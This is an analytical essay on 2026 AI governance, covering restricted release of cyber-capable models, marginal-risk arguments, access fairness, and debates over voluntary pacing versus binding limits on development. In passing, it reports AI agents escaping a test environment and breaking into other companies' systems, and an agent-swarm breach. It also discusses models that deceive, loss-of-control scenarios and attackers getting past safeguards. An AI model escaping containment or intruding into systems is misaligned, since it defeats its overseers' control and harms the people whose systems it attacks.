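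Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium each year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also draws on the nuclear case, where control took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable to some extent only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had likewise argued that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more developers appear and impedes good uses along with bad ones.

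Toner's alternative is an "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that a dangerous ability is coming and that ability becoming widely available. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting the ability sooner. She favours keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent.

The buffer helps only if people use it to prepare. Toner's suggestions include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, planning for recovery from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this work requires no AI. By her standard, a programme that gives 50 companies access to a powerful model is a start, but a water utility that never applied must also be ready when the buffer ends.

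She admits that the buffer might be too short, particularly if AI advances fast enough to create several new threats at once. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

### What a model adds to existing risk

Advocates of openness begin by asking how much danger a release adds. A model that can explain how to do something harmful may add very little if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues define this "marginal risk" as the extra risk to society from an open model, compared with existing technology, closed models or some other baseline.

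How much risk publishing a model's weights adds depends on the baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criminal gang has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with the tools it already has. That chance rises to 12% with a hosted model whose safeguards it sometimes evades, and to 15% with the same model's weights on its own computers. Publishing the weights adds five percentage points compared with existing tools, but three compared with restricted release. Most of the 15% risk existed before the weights were published, so it shouldn't all be attributed to them.

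Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. An analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied this test to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study might still be right, but it didn't show by itself that open models had made things worse.

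The marginal-risk test sometimes counts against open release. Its proposers' preliminary analysis found low marginal risk from using open models to find software flaws, but considerable risk from using them to make sexual images of real people without consent. Open image models made this far easier for unskilled people than photo-editing software did, and users could easily remove the safeguards.

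The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024. It relied on Kapoor and colleagues' explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic claims that, with Mythos Preview, models have improved enough to threaten that balance. If so, the 2024 finding no longer settles the matter, and the same test supports restriction, because in April 2026 an attacker could not get the equivalent of Mythos from a search engine.

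*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to current releases. An open model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, but one that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. The paper also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines, so the complaint Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024 remains largely justified.

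When developers use marginal risk to justify one release after another, they can miss how the risk accumulates. Each new model may add little risk to what already exists, but it then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten small increases can add up to a large one, even though every developer can truthfully report that its own contribution was small. Also comparing each release with what was available at a fixed earlier date would reveal the accumulation.

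A model's risk can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical wherever its safeguards failed. The framework proposes repeating the comparison after certain events. The developer of a hosted model can act on a bad result, but a bad result for an open model mostly helps defenders prepare.

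Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of withholding a model, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Developers of restricted models put a lot of weight on those unknown dangers. But under the test, these developers also need evidence that their own safeguards work before a closed release can be considered safer.

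### Independent research

Some research is impossible without a model's weights. Researchers can't study how a model represents ideas internally just by sending it questions. Safeguards can also hinder harmless work. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a 2022 project that needed a model without filters because it simulated how people behave, including how they abuse each other. Repeating an old experiment requires the same model, but companies regularly retire the models they host.

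Openness also lets researchers investigate a company against its wishes. Kapoor and colleagues note that outside scrutiny of digital technology has often found problems that developers missed, particularly when it came from members of the groups being harmed. But researchers need the training data as well as the weights to find out where a model's biases come from, and many open-weight developers don't publish that data.

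Developers can respond by giving selected outsiders access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was among the first organisations outside the United States to examine the original Mythos, and individual researchers can apply to the verification programmes. This is a reasonable solution for researchers testing whether a model can break into a network, because they only need to use the model. It does little for those who need the weights or want to repeat an experiment after the company has retired the model.

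Restricted release also leaves the company in control of who studies its products. A researcher who hopes to test the next version has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Even the British institute's access is uncertain. It did not get Mythos 5.1, according to one person familiar with the matter quoted in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

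### Who chooses the defenders

Kapoor and colleagues worry about power as well as safety. The developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable use for everyone who depends on it, while other people can change an open model's rules for their own purposes. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that if many products depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way, as happened when flaws in widely used Intel and ARM-based processors exposed a huge number of computers.

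Glasswing is a concrete example of this worry. Besides Anthropic, its launch partners were ten large American companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) and one American non-profit, the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Such a list makes sense for defence because these companies write or run a large share of the world's software. When Microsoft repairs a flaw, the repair reaches hundreds of millions of people. But some of the companies also sell security products, and early access gives them an advantage over competitors who were left out. A small security company can hire better people or collect better data, but it can't build a comparable model. Axios described the AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity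 and reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Countries face the same problem, as happened with ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Europe was not part of Glasswing at first, which led to calls for the EU to build its own model, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Anthropic offered ENISA access on 31 May 2026. Several outlets then reported the matter as settled. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that the agency was joining Glasswing, and SiliconANGLE cited a Financial Times report that it had already received access.

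An ENISA spokesperson told the Italian news agency Adnkronos that ENISA had not yet used the model because the two sides were still negotiating terms (Pulcini, *Cybersicurezza*, June). The talks over the type and scope of access went on for months and became harder when the White House restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, a restriction it later partly lifted. The European Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, three months after selected partners had received that model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

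By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the Commission's spokesperson said ENISA would not get, so the EU gained access to a model that was already out of date. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which made the EU less dependent on Anthropic. But both companies are American, so access to either company's models could still depend on the US government's permission.

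The companies reply that they have widened access quickly. Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing added power, water and healthcare companies. In October it moved the original members into the top tier of a programme that has published criteria and is open to applications. OpenAI reported in September that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval for Daybreak. An application process is fairer than an invitation from Anthropic, though Anthropic still writes the criteria and decides the applications. The company itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be better suited to this kind of work.

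The other part of the reply is financial support. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for Glasswing's partners and other participants. It also donated $4 million to open-source security, $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, and invited open-source maintainers to apply for access. This matters because companies everywhere rely on software maintained by a few volunteers, who rarely have a security budget. Anthropic did not say how much of the $100 million would go to maintainers and how much to partners such as Apple and Google, which could easily pay.

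OpenAI's offer is larger and aimed more directly at poorer defenders. The company promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, mostly over six months, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The offer will start in the United States and later extend to partner countries. OpenAI is also working with an organisation that supports state and local governments, because a small water company needs people who know what to do about the flaws a model finds.

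Some defenders can benefit from restricted models without applying for access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how approved partners can build Daybreak's models into security products and managed services, and by September OpenAI counted more than 35 of these. This protects more organizations but also strengthens the suppliers that the AI companies have chosen, which is another form of the "kingmaker" problem.

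### Weaker tools for honest users

Security workers often object that restriction unfairly takes tools away from the people it is meant to protect. Criminals can use an open model with its safeguards removed, steal an account, or find a way past the filters, while honest professionals who follow the rules get a model that refuses to help.

Helton reports that in April 2026 he asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a standard tool for managing code, and Anthropic's filter blocked the request as a violation of its cyber rules. He applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved within days, but then found that the model would still do something the programme forbade. His experience supports both the concern that restrictions block harmless work and the concern that they fail to stop prohibited tasks. It was one person's experience with a new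 system, however, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the programme.

Daybreak Blue has attracted more serious complaints. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model available in August, completed 1.5% of them. The same model completed 2.0% for users who had passed the checks for Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported the same gap.

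The figures make Blue look worse than it is, because OpenAI chose requests of the kind it reserves for Red and published the results to launch the Red model. Blue removes filters that block more ordinary defensive work, such as investigating a break-in, but this test did not measure that work. The general model did better than the specialised one on another OpenAI test, which involved finding flaws in a body of code and writing them up. Still, individuals can rarely get Red, so an independent researcher whose job includes proving that a flaw is exploitable may pass every check available and still not get a model's help with that task. OpenAI acknowledged the problem with an earlier specialised model, which completed only 57.3% of the requests and drew complaints from researchers about persistent refusals.

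In late October OpenAI added a condition for individuals. It told members by email that, from 29 November 2026, it would train its models on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had switched training off. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, members felt misled because Daybreak requires a security setting that automatically turns training off, so before the change, joining the programme had kept their work out of OpenAI's training data.

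A security expert's chat might contain an unrepaired flaw or a client's private code. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI did not explain whether it would filter out unrepaired flaws, how long it would keep the material or whether staff would read it. OpenAI's stated purpose was to strengthen safeguards against misuse. This is plausible, since real examples of honest security work could help a classifier raise fewer false alarms. But the people supplying those examples bear the risk of a leak, and some said they would leave the programme.

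In the same email, OpenAI announced that individuals would lose API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November, though they could still use it through Codex, the company's programming tool. Business customers were exempt from both changes. After the protests, OpenAI sent a second email promising a way to opt out of training, but did not say how it would work or when it would start. Unlike a large company, which negotiates such terms before signing a contract, an independent researcher learns of them by email and can then complain or leave.

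### The commercial motive

Companies may also have commercial reasons to restrict release. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how powerful it is. Scarcity may let the company charge more, and a company without enough processors to serve every customer would have to limit access anyway.

There is fairly good evidence that restriction has commercial benefits. Axios observed that selective access brings in revenue while Anthropic and OpenAI both consider selling shares to the public. Organisations lobbied for months to get Mythos Preview, which shows that they wanted it badly. Some of the benefit went to partners. According to a headline listed in Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos had boosted demand. Anthropic also set prices for use after the free credits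 ran out, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $125 per million it receives.

None of this establishes that the companies restricted their models to make money. The named flaws in OpenBSD and other software were real, and maintainers repaired them, so Anthropic was not promoting its model with an invented ability. Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, it sold a filtered version of the next model to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to keep access scarce. Free credits could support either view, since they reduce income now but may create paying customers later.

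The evidence that a shortage of processors explains the restrictions is weaker still. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't mention a shortage, although a company might not advertise one. OpenAI's plan to have defenders use up $1 billion of access in six months doesn't look like rationing. To test this explanation properly, an outsider would need to know how much computing capacity each company had free when it made its decisions. A shortage would look like the real reason if access widened whenever new processors arrived, while the companies' own explanation would look better if access widened when safeguards improved.

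Helton suggests another self-interested motive for restricting access, the fear of lawsuits. After an intrusion at the software company Vercel in April 2026, its chief executive said he strongly suspected that AI had helped the attackers move faster. If courts start to hold AI developers responsible for such attacks, a developer that checks its customers will be in a better position than one that doesn't. This motive could make developers more careful, as it did with banks, or it could lead them to produce paperwork that looks good in court but doesn't prevent misuse.

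A restriction can work whatever the company's motive, but the motive matters more for predicting what happens when safety and profit conflict. A company that restricts a model partly because doing so is profitable has less reason to continue once a competitor offers a similar model to everyone.

### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values. A person who thinks no private company should decide which countries can defend themselves will object to Glasswing even if it works perfectly. Most of the rest depends on facts that someone could, in principle, find out.

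The first question is how far a restricted model exceeds what attackers already have. If the gap is small, restriction mostly inconveniences honest users. If it is large, the next questions are how long it will last and whether defenders can repair enough flaws and install the fixes before it closes. Anthropic and OpenAI think defenders can do this if they move quickly. Toner thinks it depends on a much broader effort than giving out access to models.

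People also disagree about whether the controls stop a determined attacker. A control may work well against an amateur who gives up at the first refusal but fail against a government with stolen credentials. Restrictions also hinder defenders who are left out or get a weakened model. OpenAI's completion rates measure refusals on a set of difficult requests, but they don't show how many real flaws stayed open because a researcher couldn't get help. Without such a figure, neither side can say whether restriction prevents more attacks than it makes harder to stop.

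## The arguments over voluntary restraint and binding law

A developer that limits its strongest model to users who pass an identity check can still train a stronger one. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies began arguing publicly about whether to slow training, and whether companies or governments should do it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has long advocated moving fast, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the remark in July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

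"Pacing" has come to mean slowing, but not stopping, AI progress so that safety work can keep up. Some people would leave this to the companies, while others want the companies to begin and Congress to follow. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, want an enforceable limit on development. Their opponents think such a limit would do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve.

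### Leaving it to the companies

In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration had already revoked Biden-era safeguards and signalled that it preferred the industry to govern itself, according to Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the view that month that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

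Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed the call for pacing. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would restrict deployment but not limit development.

One argument for self-policing is that companies can act faster than legislatures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged legislators to hurry, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Someone with more trust in AI companies could see that slowness as a reason to leave safeguards to them, since they can change a bad one in days, as Anthropic did in June when it dropped its covert weakening of Fable 5.

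The argument is also about expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, found no agreed way to test models for loss of control or for help with chemical and biological weapons. The framework would have CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, develop such tests later with the firms it would be measuring. If a regulator must learn from companies what to measure, it may add little to what they already do. The institute itself concluded that legislators should define their terms better.

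Amodei has said that American frontier developers rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of one of his essays. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead that size, and a year's halt would use up all of it. The risk of losing the lead is an argument against any slowdown, whether voluntary or required by law. It favours voluntary restraint over law only because a company can abandon a voluntary delay if a Chinese rival gets close.

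Competition might also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. This is a plausible way to spread measures that require little sacrifice, but it is less convincing for a measure that would make a company lose the race, because the best researchers also like to work for the leading company.

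Amodei doesn't think such pressure is enough, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf wanted to stop entrusting him with so much power.

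The case for self-policing would weaken considerably if companies dropped expensive safeguards as soon as a competitor caught up. It would also weaken if a government body tested models competently and quickly enough to keep up with releases.

### Voluntary steps first, then law

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison later recorded 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

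The signatories wanted the means of slowing down to exist in case the world needed them. They did not ask for a slowdown or promise to slow anything themselves. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, but its statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Six weeks later, OpenAI asked for legislation before the end of the year. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. He wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and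 incident reporting. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists evaluation gates, which a model would have to pass before deployment. Such gates would not cover training or internal use.

OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and didn't want governments to use the rules to restrict open models. It also favoured defining the conditions that would justify slowing or stopping development. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) noted that the company named no federal bill, and that Congress would still have to settle the capability thresholds and the evaluators' powers.

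OpenAI's own commitments in September were mostly political. It promised to support state laws, including four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to endorse, until Congress acted. It also proposed voluntary standards among developers for monitoring models and reporting serious incidents, to complement government oversight. It did not offer to limit its training while it waited for a law.

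OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a political group that wants federal law to override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. This is one reason for legislators to be cautious about the promise on state laws, even though his donations aren't company policy.

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a mechanism to keep national and international standards compatible, and for common measurements and incident reports. The company wanted the United States to lead.

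### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic promised

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the fullest case for combining voluntary steps with law. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI, he wrote, had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the breach at the model repository Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

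He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so studying their misbehaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying. He thought that spending an extra year or two on safety before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

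His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
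3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and considered them key to verifying any promise about pace. He thought the second step would need government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. But passing laws takes time, he wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

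On 30 November he published the sequel, which proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. He wanted these to be a minimum that states could exceed, according to the passages quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that complied with the law could still be sued if it carelessly caused harm.

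Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a model that advances the frontier must wait before using it to improve future models. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company finishes a better model every 120 days. Under a 14-day wait, the newest model can help build its successor for the remaining 106 days. Under a 90-day wait, it can help for only 30. If better models arrived every 80 days, the 90-day wait would prevent the newest model from ever helping to build its immediate successor. The rule therefore restrains a company more as its development speeds up, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor. However, older models could still do the work, and the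 company would have to decide what counts as safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and better at AI research.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). It gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. These are real but small limits on development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as observing that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants for everybody. The difference, 46 to 76 days, may roughly indicate how much more delay Anthropic thinks it can accept only if its rivals do too.

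### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, a few hours after Amodei's sequel. *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and has asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

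A threshold needs a measurement, and OpenAI suggested perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave two successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if each piece had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive because it tends to fall steadily as models improve, so a regulator might be able to anticipate when models will reach a threshold.

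But developers use different test texts and divide text into pieces of different sizes, which changes the result. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Pachocki acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more capable without crossing the limit. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. It also didn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do, so it is proposing shared standards more than law.

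The main weakness of acting first and legislating later is that the legislation may never pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it. If several years passed with more evaluators and more essays but no statute, voluntary steps would appear to have replaced law. Evidence that companies kept evaluators away from the training runs that mattered would also count heavily against the approach, because every later step depends on the evaluators.

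### The case for a binding limit on development

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Signing did not commit anyone to changing their own work. The proposed ban would still let companies improve and sell narrower AI systems.

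The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an international agreement to carry out such a ban. The draft would limit the size of training runs and have inspectors monitor the specialised chips that large runs need. The team accepted that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but it considered these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race to superintelligence.

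Advocates of binding limits argue that withholding a model from customers doesn't remove some of the worst risks, which arise while the developer is training the model or using it internally. In their view, each company can gain by continuing while its rivals slow down, and it loses badly if it slows down and they don't. Companies are therefore most likely to break a promise to slow down when they are close to a decisive advance, which is also when the promise matters most. They conclude that only an authority able to punish every developer can change these incentives, and that it must eventually be international because developers work in several countries.

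Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, after a standard problem in game theory. With invented numbers, where a higher number is better for the company, its choices look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

The company gains 1 more by continuing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both had slowed down. A fine of more than 1 for continuing solves the problem if it is certain to be imposed. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed 4. Weaker inspections require harsher punishment, which is why Amodei's plan and the draft treaty both depend so much on verification.

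However, voluntary restraint could still work under the table's payoffs, because companies face the choice repeatedly and each can agree to slow down for as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains 1 now but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when 2d/(1 − d) is at least 1, which means d must be at least one third. That isn't a demanding condition for an ordinary business.

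Voluntary restraint breaks down in two cases that seem relevant to AI. The first is when companies can't see each other's training. OpenAI complained of this on 30 November, when it said it had paused training its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The second is when a company believes the present round will decide the race, so later punishment hardly matters. Recursive self-improvement makes this easier to believe, because a small lead might grow by itself.

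The table also leaves out that the company could itself suffer from a disaster it caused. If it thought disaster likely enough, it would stop out of self-interest, and Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The newsletter writer thezvi, who wants stronger limits than Amodei does, objected that Amodei never explained why he thinks Anthropic would recognise that moment.

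thezvi also pressed Amodei on what seems to be the main point of disagreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but also because he values the benefits and thinks AI can be safe. A verified treaty that included China would answer the first objection but not the other two. thezvi wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, he and the campaigners for a ban disagree mostly about diplomacy; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

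The case for a binding limit would be much weaker if several companies kept expensive promises while a competitor was overtaking them. Good evidence that training and internal use are fairly safe would also weaken it. So would good evidence that hidden training runs would evade any inspection system, because a ban would then mainly stop the developers honest enough to obey it.

### Why binding limits might do more harm

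Opponents of binding limits can accept that companies' voluntary promises are unreliable and still expect the law to be worse.

A common fear is that the leading companies would write the rules. Critics close to the White House accuse them of lobbying for regulation that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the same complaint about Amodei's sequel. He argued that rules for frontier developers, which can afford large legal teams, would let the incumbents keep new competitors out.

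Anthropic and OpenAI reply that they want to exempt small developers. This helps a start-up that never reaches the frontier, but a challenger that did reach it would face tests that its largest competitors had helped design. Auditing is also open to capture, because a company may choose the most lenient auditor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 tried to prevent this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

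An industry's support for regulation doesn't show that the regulation is bad. American airline executives asked for federal oversight in the 1920s, when fatal crashes were routine, and got the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Lehane cites aviation as a model because other countries later adopted American safety standards. The comparison is only partly reassuring because experts still disagree about how to recognise a dangerous model, while a plane crash is obvious to everyone.

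Le Pogam also objected that Amodei wrote at length about making AI behave well but not at all about the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. A government that can stop a training run can also delay a company it dislikes or demand favours for letting the run continue. Courts, published criteria and fixed time limits would reduce this danger. A ban enforced by inspectors worldwide would need stronger protections than a rule about incident reports.

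Limits could also move development elsewhere. If the United States stopped large training runs, Chinese developers would have time to catch up, and some American researchers and investors might leave. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment while American companies slow down. But this makes it harder to reach an agreement with China. China's *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

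Someone can want mandatory rules and still oppose limits on growth, as Lehane does. In a November memo, he warned that supporting a moratorium on data centres could become the 2028 equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, according to *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026). The warning concerned how the vote would look later and included no evidence about where the data centres would go instead.

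Finally, rules may go out of date. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static technology, and that their definitions may not fit future models. The Institute for Security and Technology cites as a precedent a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

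Anthropic's June proposal would have officials review its criteria at least once a year. It would also gradually replace thresholds based on computing power with thresholds based on ability, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. Regular revision makes a rule less likely to become outdated, but it also gives companies a new chance each year to weaken it.

These objections would be much weaker if a binding rule changed how the largest developers behaved without increasing their market share or driving work abroad. A rule that stayed useful through several generations of models would be particularly strong evidence against the worry that rules become outdated.

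### The factual disputes

Several of these arguments depend on questions of fact:

- Do vetting, filters and security around model weights stop a determined attacker? If they mostly don't, companies can't offer restricted release as a substitute for limits on training.
- How long does it take for others to match a restricted model? Congress is more likely to finish a law during a two-year lead than during a four-month one.
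- How much danger arises before release, during training and internal use? The case for development limits depends on this more than on anything else.
- Do developers keep their promises when doing so costs them money or their lead? A good record would help those who trust the companies, though promises kept in easy conditions say little about hard ones.
- What have existing laws made developers do, and could a government or a treaty detect a forbidden training run? If the answers are "very little" and "no", a binding limit would be binding only on paper.

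## Whether the controls stop determined misuse

The controls on hosted models stop most people who try once, and they make misuse slower and harder for those who keep trying. They have not kept out skilled attackers. British government testers have found a way past the safeguards of every model they attacked, and developers have described spies and criminals who used a model for weeks before losing access. A developer can realistically hope to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, or take so long that somebody notices.

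### Four kinds of attacker

A casual user asks a harmful question from his own account, gets a refusal and gives up. A persistent amateur has plenty of time and copies tricks from public forums, but has little money and couldn't invent new tricks. An organised criminal group can buy stolen accounts and employ specialists, and it drops any method that stops making money. A state has experts and patience, can recruit someone inside a company, and can fall back on its own models.

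The main layers of control work roughly like this against each of them:

| Attacker | Identity and country checks | Refusals and classifiers | Monitoring and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Little effect on ordinary accounts; keep him out of restricted models | Usually enough in well-guarded subjects | Seldom needed |
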